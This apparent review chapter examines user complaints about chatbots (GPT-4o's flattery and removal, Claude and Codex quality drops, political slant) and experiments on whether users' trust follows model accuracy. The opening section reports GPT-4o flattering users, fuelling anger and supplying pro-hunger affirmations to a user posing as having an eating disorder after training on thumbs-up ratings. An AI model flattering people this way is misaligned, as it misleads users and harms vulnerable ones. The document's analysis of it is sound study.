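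### Flattery: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, but users noticed within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT supplied them.

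OpenAI agreed with the complaint. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the update's mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, along with safety tests that focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users. Staff experts chatted with the model, and a small number of ordinary users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions by people's ratings and usage. The automated results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the update, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the experts said the model felt slightly off,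 though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The experts' vague impression turned out to be better evidence than the scores. It is unclear how reliable such impressions generally are, because OpenAI does not report how often its experts have felt uneasy about an update that caused no trouble.

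Users in the A/B test liked a model that other users soon complained about, possibly because a thumbs-up applies to a single reply, and one compliment is pleasant. A user may realise that the praise is indiscriminate only after receiving it for ten different ideas, or after seeing other people's screenshots. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, supports this explanation. In it, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

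In its later account, OpenAI says that it combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal prefers a frank reply and the thumbs-up signal prefers a flattering one:

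| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs-up signal | Total if thumbs-up counts for 10% | Total if thumbs-up counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Giving more weight to the thumbs-up signal makes the flattering reply score higher overall, even though each reply's score on each signal stays the same. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, and it described its explanation as an early assessment.

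The forum user reasonably described the flattery as manipulation, given its possible effect on users, but OpenAI's account suggests that the company trained the model on user approval without intending this result. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the episode as a mistake, but the quick withdrawal supports its account. Users were clearly right about the direction of the change, but its size is unclear because neither of OpenAI's statements includes sycophancy scores from before and after the update.

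### Coldness: what users said they had lost

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Some called the new model cold or robotic, and others wrote as if a friend had died. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it, for instance in creative work. These figures include the 6% that did both. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Most posts (59%) fitted none of the study's ten categories. The posts came from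 381 accounts, so they represent a small and vocal group.

Lai also found that part of the anger was about losing the choice of model. The language of rights appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned this loss and 14.9% of posts that did not. It appeared in 51.6% of posts that used words such as "forced", though there were only 31 of these. Language about grief and friendship was not significantly more common in posts about lost choice. A user who objects to having no choice has a valid complaint even if the new model is as warm as the old one.

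A larger study followed the movement until March 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages and used GPT-4o mini to classify them. In 22,879 of the posts, users gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Each post could count towards up to two of these categories:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
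| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 37% |
| Conversational style and quality of replies | 31% |
| Users' rights | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Public value and ethics | 25% |
| Personalised support and shared history | 11% |

Researchers can test the claims about style, quality and replacement by comparing the models' replies, but this comparison cannot test the value of a shared history, because a new model may write equally kind sentences without having been part of it.

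Reactions to the loss also varied between languages. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found emotional attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts but only 38% of the English ones. The English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of the company. Naito attributes the difference to culture, though the two groups may also have used ChatGPT for different things. Both groups had lost the same model, so the strength of people's language is a poor measure of how much its behaviour had changed.

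### Coldness: what a test found

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the claim that newer models had lost their empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios about mental health and companionship, including grief, panic attacks and a lonely retiree's growing dependence on an AI. Each scenario had ten user messages, fixed in advance. Keeman and Keeman ran every scenario five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini (a reasoning model released between the other two) and GPT-5-mini (a small model of the GPT-5 generation). This produced 210 conversations and 2,100 replies, which an LLM judge scored from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The table shows the average scores for four of them.

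| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 |

The small differences in empathy could be due to chance (p = 0.115). Newer models were significantly better at recognising when a user was in danger but more likely to give advice they should have left to a professional. In the scenario about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

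Some serious failures don't show up in the average scores. In one scenario, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes acute distress. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. A person who found GPT-4o comforting could not easily have noticed this weakness, because someone in a crisis is badly placed to judge whether a chatbot has recognised the crisis.

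The difference in empathy scores between GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o was not statistically significant, but that alone does not rule out a real difference. If we treat the conversations as independent, a rough 95% interval for GPT-5-mini's score runs from about 0.13 points below GPT-4o's to 0.33 above it, so GPT-5-mini was not much less empathetic by this measure.

The measure has several weaknesses, however. The judge was a product of the first author's company, and nobody had yet compared its scores with those of human experts. Every model had a system prompt instructing it to be warm, which may have hidden differences in their default warmth. Most empathy scores were close to 9, which left little room to distinguish a good reply from an exceptional one. The judge also scored emotional attunement and validation, while users may have been missing GPT-4o's humour, rhythm or enthusiasm.

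Keeman and Keeman suggest that users mistook the change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. They also suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more and that people remembered the best ones. Both ideas are conjecture, because no users took part in the study. The second also has weak support. Empathy scores varied only slightly more for GPT-4o than for GPT-5-mini, and they varied most for o4-mini, which inspired no comparable movement. Keeman and Keeman attribute the lack of such a movement to far fewer people having chatted with o4-mini.

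The tested versions may not have been the ones people were complaining about. Protesters in August 2025 compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, not with GPT-5-mini through an API. Wu notes that the latest fixed version of GPT-4o in the API dates from November 2024, but OpenAI kept updating the model in ChatGPT after that. Developers could also use the ChatGPT version under a separate name until OpenAI removed it in February 2026, so later tests of "GPT-4o" may not cover the version users missed.

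The tone comparisons by Findeis and colleagues also do not support the complaint that the first GPT-5 chat model was cold, since both of their judges found it friendlier than GPT-4o. But they used everyday prompts rather than emotional conversations, and they may again have tested a different version of GPT-4o.

Other evidence supports the users on a narrower point. OpenAI presented a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5, so it meant to change how the model dealt with emotional users. Some of them apparently noticed, since OpenAI later acknowledged that some users preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

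Users were also right that choosing GPT-4o no longer guaranteed a conversation with it. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. People who valued GPT-4o for emotional support were the most likely to encounter this, so someone who used it only for recipes could truthfully report no change.

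### Decline: the faults in Claude in 2025

By late August 2025, software developers were widely sharing examples of poor answers and broken code from Anthropic's Claude models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some speculated that Anthropic was limiting the models' performance or had quietly replaced them. Anthropic investigated and found three unrelated faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) gives these details:

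- Wrong servers: the system sent some requests to servers configured for a different context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- Corrupted output: a configuration error disrupted the generation of tokens for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and for Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Some replies contained odd characters or broken code.
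- Faulty word choice: an error in a compiler, the software that translates code for a particular chip, interfered with the step that picks out the likeliest next tokens. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Users were right that quality had fallen. Anthropic attributes the decline to these faults alone and says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. If this is accurate, most of the theories about secret changes were wrong. Outsiders cannot fully check Anthropic's account, but the faults affected different models on different dates, which fits a series of accidents better than a plan to save money.

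The faults also help to explain why users disagreed with one another. The routing was "sticky", so once the system had sent a user to the wrong server, that user's next messages were likely to go there too. One developer could get bad answers all afternoon while a colleague using the same model got none. If the routing fault had instead hit 16% of requests at random, a developer who sent 20 requests in that hour would have had a 97% chance of at least one bad reply (1 − 0.84²⁰). Anthropic estimated that about 30% of users of Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

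Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still complete the test task. Anthropic's privacy rules also kept its engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public record of the incident, thanks users for detailed reports that helped the company find the faults.

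### Decline: Claude Code in 2026

Similar complaints began in March 2026, this time mainly about Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reports that several users cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Others said that the company's response had left them feeling "gaslit". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in its products:

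| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster replies, but slightly less capable work |
| A fault repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | The model seemed forgetful and repetitive |
| A new system prompt limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Worse coding, including a 3% drop on one evaluation |

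Again, Anthropic's staff and tests did not reproduce the problem at first. The company had tested the new system prompt for several weeks without finding any decline, and it found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations.

This case supports the suspicious users better than the one in 2025 did. Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning effort, although its own tests had shown this would slightly reduce the quality of the work. It gave several reasons, including long delays that made the program appear frozen. The change was not secret, because the company explained it in a message inside the product, but users could easily have missed or forgotten it.

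Anthropic also states that it never intentionally degrades its models. That may be true of the networks themselves, because the API was unaffected, but Claude Code customers use the network together with its settings and system prompt. Customers who said "Claude has got worse" were right about their experience, though the underlying model had not got worse.

When Anthropic began looking into reports in early March, only one of the three changes, the lower reasoning effort, had taken effect. The fault that made the model forgetful began three weeks later. A user who complained of forgetfulness on 10 March could not have been describing that fault, even though it matched the complaint and the company later confirmed it.

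A decline of 3% would also be almost impossible to detect from personal experience. If a model's success rate fell from 60% to 57%, a researcher would need about 4,200 tasks from before the change and another 4,200 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Someone who noticed a sharp decline within a day had probably run into one of the other problems, been unlucky, or been doing work on which the model got much worse than it did on the evaluation tasks.

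### Decline: when no single cause turns up

Chance alone produces many sincere complaints. Suppose a coding tool fails at one task in five and each user gives it 20 tasks a week. The average user sees four failures, but about 3.2% of users see eight or more. Among 100,000 users, that would be about 3,200 people in a week when the tool hadn't changed. If they looked online for an explanation, they would find others with the same complaint. People may also give a tool harder work as they come to trust it, then mistake the extra failures for a decline in the tool.

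OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the Codex team had found several smaller faults and gradual changes in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged, but no single large problem that would explain a steady decline.

*Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user's own account by johnzfitch, describes a fault that the investigation missed. The fault entered the program with a release on 1 October 2025, a month before the team published its findings, and came from a security measure that ran as the program started. johnzfitch reported the cause in January 2026, with benchmarks and steps to reproduce it. The account doesn't establish how many of the earlier complaints the fault explains, but a company's failure to find a cause is weak evidence that its users imagined the problem.

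### Political slant: what readers perceive

The first three complaints were about change, so users could compare a chatbot's current and earlier behaviour. Political slant is harder to check because people disagree about what a neutral answer is. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) dealt with this by asking Americans to judge whether chatbots' answers were slanted.

The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and tried to get the kind of replies ordinary users would see. They showed the replies to 10,007 Americans without naming the models and asked them to compare the slant of two replies at a time, which produced 180,126 judgements. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans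 view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed on the general direction of the slant, and that people saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's models as the most slanted.

The strongest part of this evidence is that Democrats as well as Republicans saw a left-wing slant. If only Republicans had seen it, their own politics could have explained the result. Hiding the models' names also ruled out judgements based on a company's reputation. The method still measures perceptions, and the midpoint between American parties is not necessarily the fairest or most accurate answer to a question. Westwood and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing mainly questions about values, which facts alone cannot settle.

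They also found that a simple instruction to be neutral made the replies seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans, and increased users' satisfaction. Perceived slant therefore depends partly on wording that a developer can change quickly. With the neutrality instruction, the models expressed more ambivalence, which may improve an answer about abortion or gun control but could make an answer about a well-established fact less accurate.

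### Political slant: what developers measure

OpenAI and Anthropic published their own evaluations late in 2025, and both used LLM judges.

In October, OpenAI described a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A judge checked the replies for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, or dismissing the user's view. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in actual use showed signs of political bias.

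This last figure covers replies on every subject, including recipes and computer code. If one reply in 100 were about politics, up to 1% of the political replies could show bias and the figure would still be correct. Westwood and colleagues asked only political questions, and they counted any slant that readers perceived, even if the reply broke none of OpenAI's rules. The two results can therefore differ widely without contradicting each other.

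Anthropic's test, published in November, used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contained two requests for the same kind of help, written from opposing political positions, and the judge assessed whether the model answered both equally thoroughly and willingly. Anthropic rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Gemini did better than OpenAI's model, as it had in the readers' judgements, though the model versions were different.

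A model can do well on paired requests and still seem slanted. If a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage, and the model writes three paragraphs about the benefits and one about the costs, most readers would say that it favours the increase. But the same model could pass a paired test by writing equally excellent essays for one user who wants the case for the increase and another who wants the case against it. The readers are judging the position the model takes when nobody has specified one, while the paired test checks how well it serves people who have already chosen a side.

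Developers also decide what counts as bias in their own tests and choose the prompts and the judge. A company that trains and tests its model against the same definition of neutrality should expect a good score. *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, Free Systems) argues that until better tools exist, technology executives effectively decide the ideological direction of their models.

Averages can also hide a slant. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* compares 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters. It finds that the models' small overall lean results from extreme positions on particular topics that offset one another. On a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right), a model at −8 on one topic and 8 on another would average zero. A user who asked about only one of these topics would reasonably call the model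 left-wing or right-wing, depending on the topic.

Researchers have also asked models directly for their political opinions. *LLM Audit Miami*, a set of slides about these methods, calls this the main approach in the literature and gives sample questions such as "Do you like art and museums?" The answers are self-reports, with the same weaknesses as those in personality tests, and few users seeking a chatbot's help would ask such questions.

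Ratings of chatbot replies from the first half of 2025 give good support to the complaint that those models lean left on questions about values in American politics. The ratings do not show that any company intended the slant, and they may not apply to the models of late 2026. To find out whether users' opinions of the newer models are fair, researchers would again need to show readers the replies without naming the models.

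### Who complains, and about which version

People who complain in public are not a random sample of users, and most of their complaints are not about character. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026) analysed 17,012 reviews of six chatbot apps, written between September 2025 and May 2026. Reviews were most often negative when they were about advertisements (91%), logging in (89%), unreliable servers (83%) or subscription prices (73%). Claude had the largest share of negative reviews, at 47.7%, but also a core of very enthusiastic ones. A star rating is therefore a poor measure of whether users find a chatbot honest or kind.

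Satisfied users have less reason to post, and a popular hashtag encourages others to describe their experience in the same terms. Lai also notes that people may exaggerate grief or anger for a public audience. Researchers can use post counts to identify grievances, but not to estimate what share of all users hold them.

A screenshot also rarely includes the whole conversation, the chatbot's memory of earlier ones or the user's custom instructions, and people share the most striking replies they get. OpenAI found that memory made GPT-4o's flattery worse in some cases, so someone with a long chat history could have seen behaviour that a researcher with a new account would not reproduce.

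Often nobody can identify the exact version behind a complaint. Naito limited the study of GPT-5's launch to 48 hours because OpenAI kept changing the system's prompts and settings without documentation, and outsiders could not tell which configuration they were using. By the time researchers have designed a test, the version people complained about may no longer exist.

The most useful complaints include enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the faults in Claude Code because users had sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples. The Codex fault had been in the program for three months when johnzfitch reported its cause, with benchmarks, and a fix followed the next day.

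## Whether trust in a model follows its accuracy

The users who complained about ChatGPT and Claude had often noticed real changes, but deciding whether to act on an answer requires judging that particular answer. In experiments, people's trust followed a model's accuracy only weakly. It depended more on how the model worded its answer, how much explanation it gave and how intelligent people thought it was.

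### What appropriate trust means

Long before chatbots existed, engineers faced the problem of people trusting machines too much or too little. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, provides the standard framework. In one of its examples, the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation failed and the crew did not step in. In another, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

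Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, a person or machine, will help someone achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust influences reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not fully determine it. Someone may trust a machine but have no time to set it up, or doubt it but use it anyway because she is too busy to do the work herself.

They describe how well trust fits a machine in three ways, which the tax user from the earlier example can illustrate:

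- Calibration is the overall match between trust and ability. If her chatbot gets 80% of tax figures right and she expects 95%, she overtrusts it. If she expects 50%, she distrusts it.
- Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's ability changes. If the chatbot is right about 95% of simple deductions and 50% of questions about foreign income, but her trust falls only from 85% to 80%, her resolution is poor.
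- Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. She might trust the chatbot's arithmetic more than its knowledge of tax law, or trust it less just after an update.

Believing that a chatbot is honest does little to improve the resolution or specificity of a user's trust, because honesty seems to apply to everything the chatbot writes. Her trust could match the chatbot's accuracy on average and still not help her decide which figure to check.

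Lee and See also distinguish trust based on how well a machine performs, how it works, and why people designed it. They argue that trust based on understanding motives is less fragile than trust based only on performance. A user who believes a chatbot is on her side may therefore keep trusting it after mistakes that should have made her doubt it.

### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers measure reliance by giving people a mixture of right and wrong answers and recording which ones they follow. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did this with 308 Americans in August 2024, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. As in the companion-video experiment, there were eight difficult two-choice questions with replies from a fictitious chatbot called Theta, and half the replies were wrong. The table shows the average result for every 100 right and 100 wrong replies.

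| | Participant gave Theta's answer | Participant gave the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 75 (appropriate reliance) | 25 (under-reliance) |
| Theta was wrong | 77 (over-reliance) | 23 (appropriate rejection) |

Participants followed 77% of the wrong replies (the over-reliance rate) and rejected 25% of the right ones (the under-reliance rate). Because they followed wrong replies about as often as right ones, they answered only 98 of 200 questions correctly, about as many as they would have by tossing a coin.

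These rates probably make people look more gullible than they are. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. Participants who would have given Theta's answer anyway also count as having followed it. Some experiments avoid this by asking people to answer before they see the advice, then recording whether they change their answer.

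The number of mistakes also depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a model is right 95 times out of 100 and people follow it at the rates in the table. They would accept about four wrong answers and reject about 24 right ones, so under-reliance would cause about six times as many mistakes as over-reliance. People might trust a better model more, but a high over-reliance rate does not by itself mean they should trust the model less.

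### The model's confidence and the user's

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Users do not normally see these probabilities, which contain information about the accuracy of the model's output. Researchers can use them to measure the model's confidence in an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this confidence with people's confidence in the same answers.

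GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The researchers measured each model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen letter. GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions, then judged whether each answer was true. Its confidence was the probability it gave to "true". In the first experiment, 122 people saw questions with a model's answer and its usual explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

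The researchers used two measures. For calibration error, they sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated

error = Σ (n / N) × |average confidence − share correct|

where n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total, and Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. Suppose a user is 90% sure of 20 answers, of which 12 are right, and 50% sure of another 20, of which 10 are right. Her error is ½ × |0.9 − 0.6| + ½ × |0.5 − 0.5| = 0.15.

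The second measure, AUC, is the probability that confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence is assigned at random and 1 when discrimination is perfect. AUC is close to what Lee and See call resolution.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
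| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People could tell the models' right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, though the models' probabilities could be used to distinguish them fairly well. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not measurably better at this than others.

People's calibration error was also much larger than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people overestimated the models. The choice of questions explains part of the overestimate. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and people who expected the models' usual accuracy would have been too confident. This does not explain the low AUC, because someone who is 20 points too confident about every answer can still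 rank all the right answers above the wrong ones.

In a second experiment with 179 people, the researchers varied the certainty expressed in the model's answers ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of the explanation (long, short or none). People were more confident in an answer when its wording was more certain. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied the wording regardless of the model's actual confidence.

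Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. From their existing data, they kept only the responses where the two matched, such as "not sure" for an answer the model had given a low probability. For these responses, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Participants' own answers did not improve, though. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also answered each question themselves, and chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. An accurate "not sure" helped them see which answers to doubt, but they did not know better ones. Such a warning would be more useful to the tax user, who can look up the figure.

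The researchers suggest, but did not test, two reasons why explanations sound more confident than the models' probabilities. One is that models are trained on human preferences, and raters may favour long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues varied what Theta's replies contained. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

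| Theta's reply contained | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people follow answers more often, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources made them follow right answers more often and wrong ones less often. But these sources were links to real and mostly accurate pages, which chatbots do not always provide.

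Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not click. Some of this difference may exist because careful people click more.

The best format for a model's answers depends on its accuracy. Theta was right half the time, and participants answered 52.6% of questions correctly when they saw sources alone and 51.5% when they saw sources and an explanation. If they followed the right and wrong answers of a 90% accurate model at the same rates, they would answer 69% correctly with sources alone and 74% with both, because rejecting right answers would then be the more common mistake.

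Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The three questions involved, rather than the contradictions, may explain part of this difference.

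A folk theory may be part of why people find a chatbot's explanations so persuasive. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. At least nine took its explanations as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached the answer, while three with more technical knowledge firmly rejected this idea. An explanation can give good reasons for an answer without describing the process that produced it, so someone who overlooks this difference may take a tidy explanation as evidence of careful work.

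*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people rated a chatbot's answers as more trustworthy when the answers contained citations, though random citations raised ratings less than accurate ones. People who checked the citations tended to give lower ratings. The paper attributes this to sceptical people being the ones who check.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right half the time. Participants could search the web or ask another AI system, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing views, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some people checked every time and others never did. In Lee and See's terms, both groups had poor resolution, because they had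 decided what to do before reading the answer.

Participants who consulted another AI system were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. The people who consulted a second system may have differed in other ways, so doing so may not have caused their higher accuracy.

### The same phrase from different speakers

A chatbot's manner can also change how people respond to the same expression of confidence. In *Rel-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game with an AI agent. Participants saw a question and the opening of the agent's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", but not the answer. They could rely on the agent or look the answer up later. Relying on the agent gained points if it was right and lost points if it was wrong, while looking the answer up earned no points. Fifty people took part in each of three experiments.

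In one experiment, an agent began half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!". Participants rated it 33% warmer and 8% more competent than an otherwise identical agent, but relied on it only 1.7% more. The paper's summary gives a figure of 30%, but that is the difference in reliance between groups of participants who had different opinions of the agent's competence, not the effect of the greeting. In an analysis of both ratings together, perceived competence predicted reliance better than perceived warmth did.

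The second experiment compared two agents that both used moderately confident phrases, but one otherwise sounded certain and the other doubtful. Participants relied on the same moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when the doubtful agent used them. Yet they rated this agent less competent (2.45 against 3.35 out of 5), and only 40% wanted to work with it again, compared with 74% for the confident one.

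People apparently judged each phrase against the agent's usual way of speaking, as they might with a cautious colleague who for once sounds fairly sure. This makes sense if the agent's usual way of speaking reflects how reliable it is. But a user who moves to a new chatbot could misread its "I think" until she learns how often it uses the phrase.

In the third experiment, which varied the subject, people relied on moderately confident phrases 58.5% of the time for college mathematics and 49.6% for law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of AI as a machine that is good at calculating. If so, a folk theory based on older computers influenced how they used language models.

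Warmth had a clearer effect in the 2026 experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Participants with a warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often than those with a neutral one. But in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a friendly tone made no significant difference to whether people thought they had behaved well in a dispute. People may depend more on a chatbot's manner when they have no opinion of their own, as with an obscure fact, but nobody has compared the two kinds of question directly.

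### Attributed intelligence and attributed feeling

If people rely on a chatbot because of the character they attribute to it, those who see more of a mind in it might follow its advice more often. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming tested this with 410 Americans in the summer of 2024 (*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 2025). Participants rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on 20 mental capacities. Their ratings averaged 59 for the ten capacities related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and 12 for the ten related to feeling, such as happiness and fear.

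Participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice labelled as ChatGPT's and could change their minds. The advice contradicted them 39% of the time, and in 58% of those cases they switched to it.

People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often, while those who credited it with more feeling switched slightly less often. The researchers suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and so as a worse source of facts.

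Participants also rated whether ChatGPT was conscious. Those who gave higher ratings reported more trust in its advice in general (r = 0.25), but they did not follow it more. If anything, they switched slightly less often (r = −0.10). Someone who talks about a chatbot as if it were conscious may therefore say she trusts it without relying on it more than other people do.

Here too, participants who received better advice were not significantly more likely to take it. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, some more accurately than others. On average, it was right 62.5% of the time, almost the same as participants' own first answers, so following it barely changed their scores.

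The experiment does not show that attributing intelligence causes reliance, because people who are inclined to trust a chatbot may both rate it as intelligent and take its advice. The questions were purely factual, and Colombatto and colleagues acknowledge that attributing feelings to a chatbot might matter more when the advice is about relationships or mental health. In both this study and that of Zhou and colleagues, how able a chatbot seemed predicted reliance better than how warm or sentient it seemed. The 20 capacities did not include honesty or kindness, so the results leave open how much a user's belief that a chatbot is candid affects what she does.

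### Looking for faults and running into them

Testing a chatbot may not correct users' trust in it. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 people in the United States to look for problematic, questionable or unfair replies. Over 551 conversations, they often failed to find the problems they expected. They considered the chatbot more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found problems. Those who had trusted it more at the start were also less likely to report problems.

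Finding no mistakes is good evidence of accuracy only if the search was likely to reveal them. If a chatbot answers one question in ten wrongly, a user who asks ten questions has a 35% chance of seeing no mistakes (0.9¹⁰), even if she would recognise every one. An ordinary user would recognise fewer. Tolsdorf and colleagues conclude that people have sensible worries about chatbots but are poorly equipped to uncover the problems.

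Other users discover faults by accident. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. About two-thirds of those who used language models had encountered a hallucination. When asked how such experiences had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small drop and 31% a significant loss. Those who reported no change could have dismissed the error or already been wary.

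Some participants had not known about hallucinations and apparently lost trust when the survey showed them an example. One of them had been using ChatGPT to summarise many texts. The chatbot had not become less accurate during the survey, but these participants had learned something about it that they had not learned from using it.

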